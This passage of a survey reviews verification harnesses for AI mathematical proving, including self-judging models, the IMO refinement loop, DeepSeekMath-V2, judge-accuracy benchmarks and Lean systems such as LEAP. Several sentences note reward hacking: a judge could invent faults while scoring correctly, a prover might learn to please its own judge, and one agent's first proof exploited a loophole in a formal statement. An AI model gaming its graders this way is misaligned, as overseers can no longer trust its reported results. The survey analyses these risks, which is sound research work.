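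Chen and colleagues tested whether training could teach a model to really check its own work. They trained two copies of each of three small Qwen2.5 models on the same mathematics problems. They rewarded one copy for solving the problems and the other only for correctly judging whether its own solutions were right. The judging copies learned to solve problems about as well as the solving copies. Across six benchmarks, the judging copies averaged 21.7%, 29.5% and 38.4%, from the smallest model to the largest, compared with 20.2%, 28.5% and 38.9% for the solving copies. The largest judging copy also wrote only about a quarter as much text per problem as the largest solving copy.

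Training a model to solve problems did not reliably make it better at judging solutions. When copies of the smallest model judged another model's solutions, the copy trained to solve was right 46% of the time, the same as before training, while the copy trained to judge was right 62% of the time. The difference nearly disappeared in the largest model, where training to solve raised judging accuracy from 64% to 69% and training to judge raised it to 70%. Even the largest model has only 7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so the asymmetry may not carry over to frontier models.

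### Does it matter which model judges?

Lu and colleagues made the broadest comparison of judges, covering 37 open models and nine benchmarks. They measured "verifier gain", the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the solver's ordinary accuracy. That share is the highest accuracy that retrying can reach. In a check on 144 pairs of models, verifier gain predicted the actual gains well once the harness allowed ten attempts.

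The gain from judging was smallest when a model judged its own answers, larger when it judged another model from its family, and largest when it judged a model from a different family. The strongest reasoning models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, gained almost nothing from judging themselves. A judge was more likely to accept a wrong answer when its own solutions to the same problems were similar to those of the model it judged. In both Qwen families, reasoning training made models more likely to accept their own wrong answers but more useful as judges of models from other families.

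The advice to pick a judge from another model family seems sound, but the comparison overstates how much a shared family matters. A strong model that judges itself checks only a strong model's answers. If 90% of those are right, the gain cannot exceed 10 percentage points, and the remaining mistakes are likely to be subtle. When the same model judges other families, it also checks answers from much weaker solvers, which leave more room for improvement and contain cruder errors. A fairer test would keep the solver the same and change only the judge. The study also included no frontier models and none larger than 72 billion parameters.

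Gains also varied by task. They were largest on arithmetic, competition mathematics, Sudoku and a logic puzzle called 3SAT, and smaller on tests of factual knowledge. A model that doesn't know a fact cannot check it by reasoning harder.

### A checking loop at the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets six problems that require full written proofs. Models did poorly on the 2025 problems when they worked alone. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, put a harness around three of those models, with no web search, code or other tools. One model played every part:

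1. It writes a solution. The prompt asks for rigour above all and tells the model to offer a partial result if it cannot find a complete proof.
2. It reviews and improves its draft. Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 tokens of reasoning per call and nearly always used them all on the first draft, so this step mainly gives it time to finish.
3. A fresh prompt makes the model a grader. It goes through the solution step by step and writes a report, but must not repair anything.
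4. The model may review the report and delete complaints that are mistaken.
5. It revises the solution in the light of the report, and the loop returns to step 3.
6. The harness accepts a solution that passes the grader five times, and abandons one that keeps showing serious faults.

The grader sorts faults into critical errors, which break the argument, and justification gaps, which are steps that may be true but lack a proper argument. The prompt's example of a critical error is concluding that A − C > B − D from A > B and C > D. This fails when A = 3, B = 2, C = 5 and D = 1, since −2 is not greater than 1. After a justification gap, the grader assumes the step is true and continues checking, so one report can cover the whole proof.

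| Model | Best of 32 solutions, chosen by the model | With the harness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.6% | 5 of 6 problems |
| Grok-4 | 21.4% | 5 of 6 problems |
| GPT-5 | 38.1% | 5 of 6 problems |

The baseline scores come from MathArena, an independent evaluation project, where each model wrote 32 solutions per problem and picked one for human grading. The improvement is therefore more impressive than it would be over a single attempt. However, the two columns are not matched for number of model calls. With the harness, a solution that needs no revision takes at least seven calls (one to write, one to improve, five to check), and each revision adds two or three. The harness also restarts from scratch when a run fails. Huang and Yang don't report the total number of calls, so their paper doesn't show whether the loop beat 32 attempts by using its calls better or by using more of them.

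In the first experiments, Gemini also had hints to try induction on one problem and coordinates on another. It later solved both without hints, at a higher cost. All three models failed on Problem 6. Gemini's attempt relied on the false claim that every tile in a grid must lie entirely on one side of the uncovered squares.

Better evidence came from a contest held after Huang and Yang released their code. MathArena ran the harness with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for university students. The system scored 94.5%, which would have placed third among 434 human participants. Gemini alone scored 57.7%, which would have placed 92nd.

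The five consecutive passes required in step 6 are the strictest part of the design. If a judge overlooks a particular error 20% of the time, and each reading is independent, it will overlook the error five times in a row in only about 1 in 3,000 proofs that contain it. Requiring five passes also causes more false rejections. A judge that wrongly faults a correct proof 10% of the time will pass it five times in a row only 59% of the time. This tradeoff is good in a loop that can revise and try again. But repetition doesn't help with an error that the judge overlooks every time. Huang and Yang report that their grader seldom missed critical errors, and that a few more runs usually caught those it did miss. This was their impression from long use, and they did not measure it.

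### Building the judge into the model

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained a model to both write and check proofs. They started with 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and paid mathematicians to score a sample of the proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed). They then trained a judge to list the faults in a proof and score it, rewarding the judge more the closer its score was to the human one.

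A judge could earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right score while inventing the faults. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second judge, a "meta-verifier", to check whether the faults in a report were real and justified the score. When they included its rating in the reward, the average quality of the reports, as measured by the meta-verifier itself, rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the scores remained as accurate as before. Other harnesses divide the work in the same way without special training. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes one, OSVerify, in which one agent proposes errors and another validates them.

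The team next trained a model to write proofs. Before this training, the model tended to rate its own proofs as correct even when the separate judge easily found flaws in them. To encourage accurate self-assessment, the team based 76% of the new reward on the proof and 24% on the model's assessment of it. A correct proof with an accurate assessment received 1. A proof that deserved no credit received 0.24 if the model identified its flaws and 0 if the model rated it as correct.

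For the hardest problems, DeepSeekMath-V2's harness generated 64 proofs and ran 64 checks on each, for a total of 4,096 checks before any revision. It kept the 64 best proofs and paired each with eight of its reviews to produce new versions. It repeated this for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. Human experts graded the results. The model solved 5 of 6 problems from the 2025 IMO. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human participant scored 90.

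Every fully solved problem had a proof that passed all 64 checks, and for the others the model usually identified the real faults in its own work. For even half of all correct proofs to pass 64 checks, the judge must raise a false alarm on at most about 1% of checks. The agreement with the experts is encouraging, but it covers only two dozen problems from three contests. Shao and colleagues also show proofs improving over up to eight rounds of self-checking on a set of IMO candidate problems, but their own judge scored those proofs. Since training rewarded proofs that this judge scored highly, the improvement could partly reflect the model getting better at earning high scores from it.

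*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent that runs a version of the Gemini Deep Think model as generator, verifier and reviser, and can search the web to confirm that a theorem it cites exists. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports that Aletheia, without internet access, scored 95.1% on the advanced half of IMO-ProofBench, as graded by human experts. IMO-ProofBench is a set of competition-style proof problems, and its advanced half imitates full IMO papers. The score is for the whole system, so it cannot show how much the verifier added to an already strong model.

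### How accurate are model judges?

A harness with a good enough solver can score well in a competition even if its judge is poor, so measuring the judge's accuracy requires proofs that humans have already marked. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collected 80 recent competition problems and 200 solutions to them by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Mathematically trained annotators spent more than 500 hours marking all 1,860 steps. A step counted as wrong if it contained a mistake, relied on an earlier mistake or lacked enough support. The annotators marked 42% of the steps wrong.

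The study then tested 29 judges. The scores below are balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of correct items a judge accepts and the share of flawed items it rejects. A judge that accepts everything scores 50%.

| Judge | Single steps | Whole solutions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.5% | 89.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.4% | 85.7% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 78.1% | 83.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.6% | 78.2% |
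| GPT-4.1 | 56.2% | 58.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 54.3% | 57.0% |

Weak judges marked nearly every step as correct. The published averages imply that Llama-3.3-70B accepted about 98% of the correct steps but caught only about 10% of the wrong ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 88% and caught 78%. When asked to find the first wrong step, GPT-5 scored 70.6% and Gemini 52.5%, and both did better when they marked every step in turn.

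The undetected mistakes were often omissions. In one solution, Gemini wrote that two expressions were equal everywhere but proved it only at a single point, and the open judge Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step. The judge also accepted a proof by cases that omitted one case.

In Hard2Verify, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed more errors in its own solutions than in those of the other two models. GPT-5 also missed the most errors in Gemini's solutions, so the cause was apparently that Gemini's errors were hard to spot, not that Gemini favoured its own work.

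The judges improved with more reasoning effort but not with more votes. On a related measure that penalises lopsided judges, gpt-oss-120B rose from 61 to 75 when it moved from low to high reasoning effort. For the smaller gpt-oss-20B, a majority vote of up to 16 quick judgements was no better than a single one. This is compatible with the five passes of Huang and Yang, which require unanimity. A majority vote cancels random slips in judgement, but if most readings miss an error, so does the majority. Under unanimity, one objection in five is enough to block the proof.

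Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, tested newer judges on three collections of model-written competition proofs with human grades. Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for the small open model Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also measured consistency by asking each judge the same question three times and counting how often all three verdicts agreed. The small open models were up to 25% less consistent than the frontier ones. When a harness retries after each rejection, an inconsistent judge is more likely to eventually accept a bad proof.

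The wording of the prompt mattered more than the choice of model. One prompt that required strict step-by-step grading cut GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3% because it led the model to reject many correct proofs. With any of the three prompts, the small models accepted more flawed proofs than the frontier models did. They typically either restated a faulty argument and then accepted it, or filled a gap with their own argument and passed the proof as if the author had supplied that argument. One of the most effective new prompts addressed the second error by telling the model to repair the proof and then fail it if the repair was substantial.

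GPT-OSS-120B did not find all 140 known errors with any single prompt. It found 108 with the strictest one and 137 with twelve specialised prompts combined. The prompts written to find errors also led it to reject up to 37% of correct proofs, so the final design ran 12 checks and accepted a proof when at least 8 approved. This design raised Qwen3.5-35B's score on one of the collections from 75.5% to 85.2%, about level with the frontier models. The small model evidently had most of the necessary ability but did not use it when simply asked for a grade.

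A judge can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) tests judges on more advanced mathematics, up to doctoral level, using 888 model-written proofs that experts have marked, and requires them to justify their verdicts. Requiring a justification makes it a better test for a harness that revises proofs, because a judge that correctly fails a proof but cites a nonexistent error misdirects the next draft.

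### First Proof: research problems and expert referees

Competition problems have short solutions and a familiar style. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, instead uses questions that came up in the contributors' own research and whose solutions they have not yet published. For the second round, described in *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) chose ten problems that several strong models had failed in preliminary tests. They ran four AI systems themselves in late May and early June, with no human help and a limit of 24 hours. About 30 experts then refereed the proofs, two or three to each proof, without knowing which system had written them. A proof passed if it needed at most minor revisions.

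Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing proof. The most useful comparison is between OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which received one prompt per problem, and ProofCouncil, a harness from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University that relied mainly on the same model. According to Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, ProofCouncil can also consult Claude and other models when it is stuck. Howlett puts the scores at six or seven for ProofCouncil and four or five for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The scores are ranges because some proofs fell on the border between minor and major revisions. ProofCouncil cost $3,186 for the nine problems it completed, about 30 times as much as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which cost about $106 for the same nine.

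A lead of about two problems out of ten, from one run each, is weak evidence, and the test included no system that spent $3,186 on plain repeated attempts. Abouzaid and colleagues conclude that academic harnesses can improve on their base models at a substantial cost, which is about as strong a conclusion as the results support. The extra checking also did not make the output safe to trust. *ProofCouncil* (2026) reports that referees rejected outright two of the nine proofs the system returned. However, the rules asked for an answer to every problem, so there was little benefit in withholding a doubtful one.

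The referees' complaints explain why such proofs are hard for a model to judge. The systems tended to write out the routine parts in great detail but give little detail on the hardest step, sometimes appealing to "standard arguments". They also cited papers that did not contain the claimed result, even though the harnesses tried to check citations. A judge that looks for visible mistakes will find few in the long routine passages, and the hardest step may be hidden in a single sentence. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) also notes that agents working in ordinary language miss subtle gaps, especially when they evaluate their own long proofs.

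Scores rose in the third round, which ended in October 2026. ProofCouncil solved nine of ten new problems and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). ProofCouncil again finished about two problems ahead, but the two rounds should not be averaged because both the problems and the models had changed. Scores in this round ran from −1 to 1, with zero for no submission. Siege, a harness for Claude Opus 5.5, declined to answer five of the problems and was right on three of the other five, so declining some problems did not guarantee that its remaining proofs were sound.

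*Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) credits Aletheia with six of ten problems in the first round. This result is harder to interpret because the organisers published the problems for anyone to try, did not verify that the systems worked alone, and did not grade the answers.

### Is checking easier than solving?

Harnesses with model judges depend on the idea that checking is easier than solving. A Sudoku grid, for example, is slow to fill in and quick to check, and Lu and colleagues found their largest gains on tasks of roughly this kind. Naik and colleagues found that small models came within about 10% of frontier models at judging competition proofs, which also supports the idea.

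Pandit and colleagues tested this more directly by having GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 judge their own solutions. On nearly every problem, the share of steps that a model judged accurately was higher than the share it had got right. However, a judge can match the solver's share without checking anything. If 60% of a solution's steps are right, a judge that calls every step correct will agree with the human markers on 60% of them.

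A proof also differs from a Sudoku grid in that the judge has to be satisfied with every step, since one gap can invalidate the rest. It is often easy to find a fault in a bad proof but much harder to be sure that none remains, and a harness can't stop without that assurance.

Harder problems also need a stricter judge. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct proofs and rejects 90% of flawed ones, which is close to GPT-5's result on Hard2Verify. If the solver succeeds one time in twenty, the precision formula shows that only 32% of the proofs the judge accepts are correct. Checking each proof several times and accepting it only if every check passes can raise that figure substantially, to the extent that the judge catches flaws on one check that it missed on another.

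Human referees also find proofs hard to check. Howlett notes that First Proof's graders compressed a process that usually takes half a year or more into two days. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) turned the graders' reports into a test for model judges.

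## How much does a proof assistant add?

When Lean accepts a proof, readers don't have to worry that a judge overlooked a gap. But the model must write every step in Lean, which it handles much less well than English. *LEAP*, a Google paper from June 2026, measures this tradeoff most clearly because it ran the same model on the same problems with and without a harness built around Lean.

The model was Gemini 3.1 Pro. The main test, Lean-IMO-Bench, contains the 60 problems of IMO-ProofBench, which Lean experts formalized by hand. Problems in its Basic half go up to medium Olympiad difficulty, and those in its Advanced half go up to the hardest Olympiad level. The second test was the 2025 Putnam exam, on which the median human score was 2 out of 120.

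| Test | 128 one-shot attempts | Inside LEAP, two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Lean-IMO-Bench, Basic (30 problems) | 20.0% | 83.3% |
| Lean-IMO-Bench, Advanced (30 problems) | 3.3% | 56.7% |
| Putnam 2025 (12 problems) | 0 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

The middle column already includes some help from Lean, since a problem counts as solved if Lean accepts any of the 128 proofs. Single attempts succeeded 4.6% of the time on the Basic set and 0.2% on the Advanced set. The paper's introduction gives the unaided rate as "under 10%", which fits single attempts, but with 128 attempts per problem the model solved 7 of the 60 problems, or about 12%. For 24 of the 30 Basic problems, none of the 128 attempts produced a valid proof, so to solve any of those, the harness had to raise the chance of success on each attempt.

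The gains varied by subject. LEAP solved every Basic problem outside geometry and all 14 Advanced problems in algebra and number theory. It solved only 3 of the 16 Advanced problems in combinatorics and geometry. Olympiad geometry is awkward to express in Lean without a special library, and every system in the comparison did badly on it.

### How LEAP builds a proof

LEAP uses only a general model, with no component trained specially for Lean. It works through a theorem as follows:

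1. The model writes an argument in ordinary mathematical language.
2. It translates the argument into Lean. The harness compiles the result and returns any errors for revision, and it can also search Mathlib, the shared library of theorems already proved in Lean.
3. If this fails, the model writes a blueprint, a plan in words that names smaller lemmas from which the theorem would follow.
4. It turns the blueprint into a Lean sketch. Only the new lemmas may contain `sorry`, so when Lean accepts the sketch, the theorem is certain to follow once the lemmas have proofs.
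5. A separate call to the model reviews the split. If the lemmas look irrelevant or no easier than the theorem, the harness backs up and tries another plan.
6. Each lemma becomes a new goal, and the process starts again from step 1.

The harness keeps all the goals in a graph. A goal can be split into lemmas in several competing ways, and it is proved once every lemma in any one split is proved. A lemma proved in one branch is available in every other branch, and the harness rejects any link that would make a proof depend on itself. The model can also propose lemmas that it might need later. *Goedel-Architect* (2026) describes another harness, from the same month, that uses a similar graph of lemmas and can base it on a proof in words from a stronger model or a published solution.

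### One theorem from failure to proof

Problem 6 of the Basic set gives an infinite sequence of whole numbers c₀, c₁, c₂, …, where c₀ is not zero. The task is to show that for some k, the polynomial c₀ + c₁x + … + cₖxᵏ has fewer than k real roots.

The proof depends on the number K = c₁² − 2c₀c₂. Suppose k is at least 2 and the polynomial has k different real roots. Dividing c₀ by each root and squaring the results gives k positive numbers whose sum is K. Their product is the square of a non-zero whole number, so it is at least 1. Positive numbers whose product is at least 1 have an average of at least 1, so K is at least k. So if k is larger than K, the polynomial has fewer than k different real roots. If the list begins 1, 3, 1, then K is 7, and k = 8 works whatever the later numbers are.

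In a direct attempt, the model could choose k above K, assume that there are k roots, and call `linarith`, Lean's tactic for linear inequalities, to derive the contradiction. Lean would then return an error stating that `linarith` failed to find a contradiction and listing the facts it had. The model could see from the list that the inequality k ≤ K is missing, but the error would not help it prove that inequality, which is nearly all of the mathematics.

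LEAP's sketch sets k to K + 1, or to 2 if that is larger, and proposes four lemmas:

- If the polynomial does not have fewer than k real roots, it has exactly k and its degree is k.
- In that case, if k is at least 2, then k ≤ K.
- The chosen k is at least 2.
- The chosen k is greater than K.

Given these lemmas, the theorem's own proof takes six lines. It ends by calling `linarith`, which succeeds because it has two contradictory inequalities. Lean accepts the sketch with a `sorry` in each lemma.

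The last two lemmas are trivial. The second is the difficult one, so LEAP wrote another blueprint that splits it into seven smaller lemmas. The new blueprint avoids division by using the product of the other roots instead of dividing c₀ by each root. One of the seven lemmas is simply that the coefficient of xⁱ in c₀ + c₁x + … + cₖxᵏ is cᵢ. A human author would never bother to state this, but Lean requires a proof of it.

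### Which parts of the harness matter?

The paper's tests with parts of the harness removed give a rough breakdown of the improvement.

| Gemini 3.1 Pro's set-up | Basic | Advanced |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, on average | 4.6% | 0.2% |
| Any of 128 attempts | 20.0% | 3.3% |
| One attempt with up to 20 revisions | 36.6% | not reported |
| Splitting into lemmas, without sharing them | 73.3% | 40.0% |
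| Splitting into lemmas, with sharing | 83.3% | 56.7% |

One attempt with at most 20 revisions solved 11 Basic problems, while 128 fresh attempts solved 6. Li and Li found the opposite for two small models. A frontier model can apparently use Lean's error messages. However, the evidence is one run on 30 problems, and the tested part of LEAP also writes an argument in words and searches Mathlib, which may explain some of the improvement.

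Splitting produced the largest gain in the table, doubling the number of Basic problems solved from 11 to 22, but it also had a much larger compute budget. The revision test stopped after 20 rounds, while a full LEAP run can keep opening new goals. One such run used about 10 million tokens on a single Putnam problem. A longer revision loop might have solved some of the same problems. Sharing lemmas between branches then added three Basic problems (10 percentage points) and five Advanced problems (16.7 points). This comparison is cleaner because the rest of the workflow stayed the same.

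The paper reports that Goedel-Prover-V2, an open model trained to write Lean proofs, got no benefit from revision. It scored 10.0% with 128 attempts, but 6.6% with one attempt and up to 20 revisions. The difference is only three problems solved versus two, and the revision run had far fewer attempts, so this is weak evidence that revision did harm. *Goedel-Prover-V2* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model was trained to repair proofs using Lean's errors. On PutnamBench, a collection of several hundred formalized Putnam problems, two rounds of repair raised the number it solved from 43 to 57, with 32 attempts at each problem. The repair runs had a limit of 40,000 tokens instead of 30,000, so a little of the gain may come from the higher limit.

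Specialised provers seem to need this training before they can repair failed proofs. The prover in *Compile to Compress* could not correct itself at first, so its developers trained it on pairs of failed and successful proofs of the same theorem, with a written explanation linking each pair. Goedel-Prover was trained and tested with only one or two rounds of repair, which may be why it did not do well with 20.

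The evidence that the reviewer in step 5 helps comes from a single problem, A5 from the 2025 Putnam. LEAP proved it on its second run with the reviewer and failed in all eight runs without it. If the reviewer made no difference, there would still be a one-in-five chance that the only success in the ten runs came from one of the two with the reviewer.

The failed runs do show why a reviewer could help. In one, the model had to prove that two collections of permutations were the same size. It replaced each size with its definition to produce a lemma, then reversed the replacement to produce a subgoal identical to the original goal. Lean accepted this because the goal follows from itself. The harness treated the copy as a new goal, and the model repeated the same steps until the budget ran out.

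### Why can a model solve a problem in words and fail in Lean?

Until recently, models were much better at finding answers than at proving them formally. *Discover and Prove* (Liu, Yin et al., ACL 2026) tested the open model gpt-oss-120b on 340 PutnamBench problems that ask for a specific answer. The model found the right answer to 78% of them when it worked alone and 86% when it checked and revised its solution. Goedel-Prover-V2 then had 32 attempts to prove each answer in Lean. It proved 19 of the 340, or under 6%, and 36 of all 660 problems in the benchmark.

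These figures overstate the gap in two ways. They compare answers with complete proofs, though a right answer can rest on a bad argument, and they come from two different models. But finding the answer was clearly not the main obstacle, because Goedel-Prover-V2 proved only 43 of the 660 even when the formal statement already contained the right answer.

*Hilbert* (Varambally, Voice and colleagues, 2025) cites a fairer comparison, between informal and formal proofs. Human graders found that general models could solve about 83% of PutnamBench problems in ordinary language, while the best public prover had formally proved 13%. However, the two figures come from different models.

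LEAP includes a more direct test that uses one model throughout. It gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a correct proof in words for each problem on Lean-IMO-Bench and asked it to write the whole formal proof in Lean in one go. With 128 attempts, the model solved exactly as many problems as it had without the proofs, 20.0% and 3.3%.

Much of the difficulty of writing a formal proof comes from its length. Putnam problem A5 asks which pattern of rises and falls occurs in the greatest number of orderings of the numbers from 1 to n. The answer is strict alternation. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) describes a key argument that a person could sketch in a couple of paragraphs. It cuts the ordering at its largest or smallest number and counts the two pieces separately. The Lean proof by Axiom's system is 2,054 lines long because it has to spell out every special case and all the bookkeeping.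 In another problem, it took over 60 lines to show that a certain quantity is positive, which is simple for a person.

Small error rates add up over many lines. A model that wrote 99.5% of its lines correctly would leave about ten bad lines in a 2,054-line draft. Fixing those lines when error messages show where they are is far easier than writing a perfect draft, which is why error messages can take a model from almost no successes to many.

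The language also creates difficulties of its own. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and a lemma that looks true can be false. A model that gets the name of a Mathlib theorem slightly wrong receives an error, where a human reader would have understood the reference. Varambally and colleagues found that letting their system search Mathlib raised its success rate on easier competition problems only from 97.9% to 99.2%, but cut calls to its planning model from 862 to 548 per problem that needed splitting.

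By October 2026, the gap between informal and formal proving had nearly closed on PutnamBench, where GPT-5.5 in a Lean harness proved 670 of 672 problems. The gap may persist on harder problems. On the advanced half of IMO-ProofBench, Google DeepMind's Aletheia scored 95.1% with proofs in natural language, while LEAP proved 56.7% of the same problems in Lean. The two systems differ in many ways, and geometry accounts for much of LEAP's shortfall, but requiring a formal proof can still reduce the number of problems a system solves.

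### A proof assistant cannot supply the plan

Hilbert divides the work between a general model, which plans the proof and splits it into lemmas, and a specialised prover, which tries to prove each lemma. If the prover fails, the general model checks whether the lemma is true, tries a short proof itself, and then splits the lemma again, up to five levels deep. Varambally and colleagues ran this harness on PutnamBench with two different planners and the same prover, Goedel-Prover-V2.

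| System | Solved |
|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2 alone, 184 attempts with repair | 86 of 644 |
| Hilbert, with gpt-oss-120b as planner | 88 of 660 |
| Hilbert, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as planner | 462 of 660 |

The full system of lemmas, searches and Lean checks did no better than the prover alone when it used the weaker planner, but it solved five times as many problems with the stronger one. Lean can confirm that a plan would work if its lemmas were true, but the planner still has to produce the plan.

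Hilbert's results also show that the choice of baseline can exaggerate a harness's benefit. On miniF2F, a set of 244 mostly high-school competition problems, Hilbert scored 99.2% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with about 75% for Goedel-Prover-V2 alone with four attempts per problem. With 8,192 attempts, the prover alone reached 92.2%, so more attempts close most of the gap. Hilbert also had a large budget, and its hardest problem took 22.8 million tokens.

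### How other systems compare

The LEAP paper also evaluates several other systems on Lean-IMO-Bench. Aristotle, from the company Harmonic, uses models trained for theorem proving. Numina-Lean-Agent gives Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, a set of Lean tools and lets it decide how to use them.

| System | Models | Basic | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hilbert | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Goedel-Prover-V2 | 36.6% | 6.6% |
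| Numina-Lean-Agent | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.3% | 23.3% |
| Aristotle | Its own | 76.7% | 20.0% |
| Numina-Lean-Agent | Claude Opus 4.5, advised by Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.7% | 43.3% |
| LEAP | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.3% | 56.7% |

Each system had two runs, but a run has no fixed size, and the table does not match the systems for cost. Only the two rows that use Gemini 3.1 Pro alone allow a direct comparison of harnesses, and in those LEAP leads by 40 percentage points on the Basic set. This probably exaggerates its advantage, because Numina-Lean-Agent's developers designed it around Claude and had not tuned it for Gemini. In a single run with Opus 4.5, again advised by Gemini 3.1 Pro, LEAP scored 90.0% on the Basic set. Numina-Lean-Agent scored 76.7% with the same two models, which reduces LEAP's lead to 13.3 points, or four problems. Changing the model inside Numina-Lean-Agent affected its score by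 more than this.

Aristotle also attempted the 2025 IMO. According to *Aristotle* (2025), people wrote the formal statements of the problems, and the system formalized its own lemmas and proved five of the six problems in Lean. Huang and Yang's harness also solved five, working entirely in natural language, and both systems failed on Problem 6. The proof assistant added no solved problems on that exam, but it removed the need for anyone to grade the proofs.

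### The 2025 Putnam

The Putnam has become a common test because the problems were new in December 2025 and several teams published full results. Axiom Math, a start-up, received the problems from an official proctor during the exam. Its system, AxiomProver, proved eight of them in Lean before the exam ended, so no published solutions to those eight could have leaked into the system. *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* lists the other four, A5, A6, B4 and B6, as solved in the following days. Almost all of the company's own mathematicians had failed to solve A6.

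Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Numina-Lean-Agent*, also report 12 out of 12. Claude Opus 4.5 with Lean tools solved four problems. Adding an "informal prover", in which Gemini 3 Pro wrote and checked proofs in words using a variant of Huang and Yang's loop, raised the total to 11. On A5, the system kept getting stuck on one lemma in the middle of a very long conversation. The team gave that lemma to a separate agent with a hint from GPT-5.2, and this brought the total to 12. The budget was about $50 for most problems, $300 for B6 and $1,000 for A5.

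The jump from 4 to 11 appears to support planning in words and fits LEAP's design, but the informal prover also added a second strong model, and nobody tested whether Opus 4.5 could have done the same job itself. The jump is consistent with the translation test on Lean-IMO-Bench, where a finished argument in words did not help. In a single attempt, errors in the Lean code cause almost every proof to fail, but once a harness can repair those errors, the quality of the underlying argument starts to matter.

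Lean itself does not seem essential. A French team repeated the exam with Claude Opus 4.6 in Rocq, an older proof assistant formerly called Coq. *Putnam 2025 Problems in Rocq using Opus 4.6 and Rocq-MCP* reports that the agent ran for about three days without web search, and that people stepped in only to restart it after crashes and pauses.

 The 2026 paper gives the whole instruction, which asked for a team of agents that included an expert mathematician and a devil's advocate.

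*Agentic approach for neural theorem proving in Rocq* (Baudart, Gallego Arias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent solved 10 of the 12 problems at a cost of $5,279. For one of the ten, its first proof relied on a loophole in the formal statement, and it later proved the corrected version. Roughly half of its attempts to compile a proof produced errors, which it then fixed. Rocq's standard automation, without a language model, solved 22% of the miniF2F problems and none of the Putnam problems. So on this exam, neither a proof assistant alone nor Gemini 3.1 Pro writing one-shot proofs solved any of the problems, while models using proof assistants solved most or all of them.

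The most informative comparison is in *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026). The h1 harness gives a model Lean's error messages and search tools and keeps it working until a proof passes or the money runs out. It does not tell the model to plan or split the theorem.

| System | Models | Solved | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harness | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 128 one-shot attempts per problem |
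| Hilbert | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Goedel-Prover-V2 | 4 | Two runs, up to seven days each |
| h1 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | $1,429 in total |
| Aristotle | Its own | 9 | Two runs |
| Claude Code with Rocq | Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | $5,279 in total |
| AxiomProver | Not stated | 12 | 2,682 minutes |
| Numina-Lean-Agent | Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 | 12 | Budget of about $1,800; 3,889 minutes |
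| LEAP | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | Two runs; 822 minutes |
| h1 | GPT-5.2 | 12 | $565 in total |
| h1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | About $7 per problem |

The running times are weak evidence of efficiency, because Numina-Lean-Agent did everything in sequence and the systems used different models. Reported scores can also differ for the same system. Aristotle solved nine problems in LEAP's test, missing A5, B5 and B6, but Liu, Zhou and colleagues list it with ten, missing A5 and B4. Giving systems equal numbers of attempts doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. Moalla and colleagues point out that one attempt by Goedel-Architect can include 16 revisions of its plan, while one by another harness can include 50 rounds of work.

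Opus 4.5 solved seven problems in h1 and four in Numina-Lean-Agent without the informal prover. The model is the same, so the missing prover was not the only thing that limited the lower score, although the two runs were not matched for cost.

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved none of the 12 Putnam problems in 128 one-shot attempts, but it solved all of them both in LEAP and in h1's plain loop. The model came out after the exam and may have seen solutions in training, but if so, that was not enough for it to write even one valid proof unaided. Access to Lean and permission to keep trying were enough for it to solve all 12. LEAP's compulsory splitting and graph of lemmas may have saved time, but this model did not need them to solve the problems.

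## Do elaborate harnesses still beat simple ones?

LEAP and h1's plain loop both had perfect scores on the 2025 Putnam, so we cannot tell from that exam whether LEAP's extra structure helps on harder problems. Open research problems are a better test, because every system still fails on most of them.

### Four agents and nine Erdős problems

Tsoukalas and colleagues built four versions of AlphaProof Nexus, Google DeepMind's system for open problems. All four use Gemini 3.1 Pro to write proofs and Lean to check them.

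- The basic agent is the simple loop of drafts, Lean errors and notes, run by several provers with no contact between them. When one finds a proof, the rest stop.
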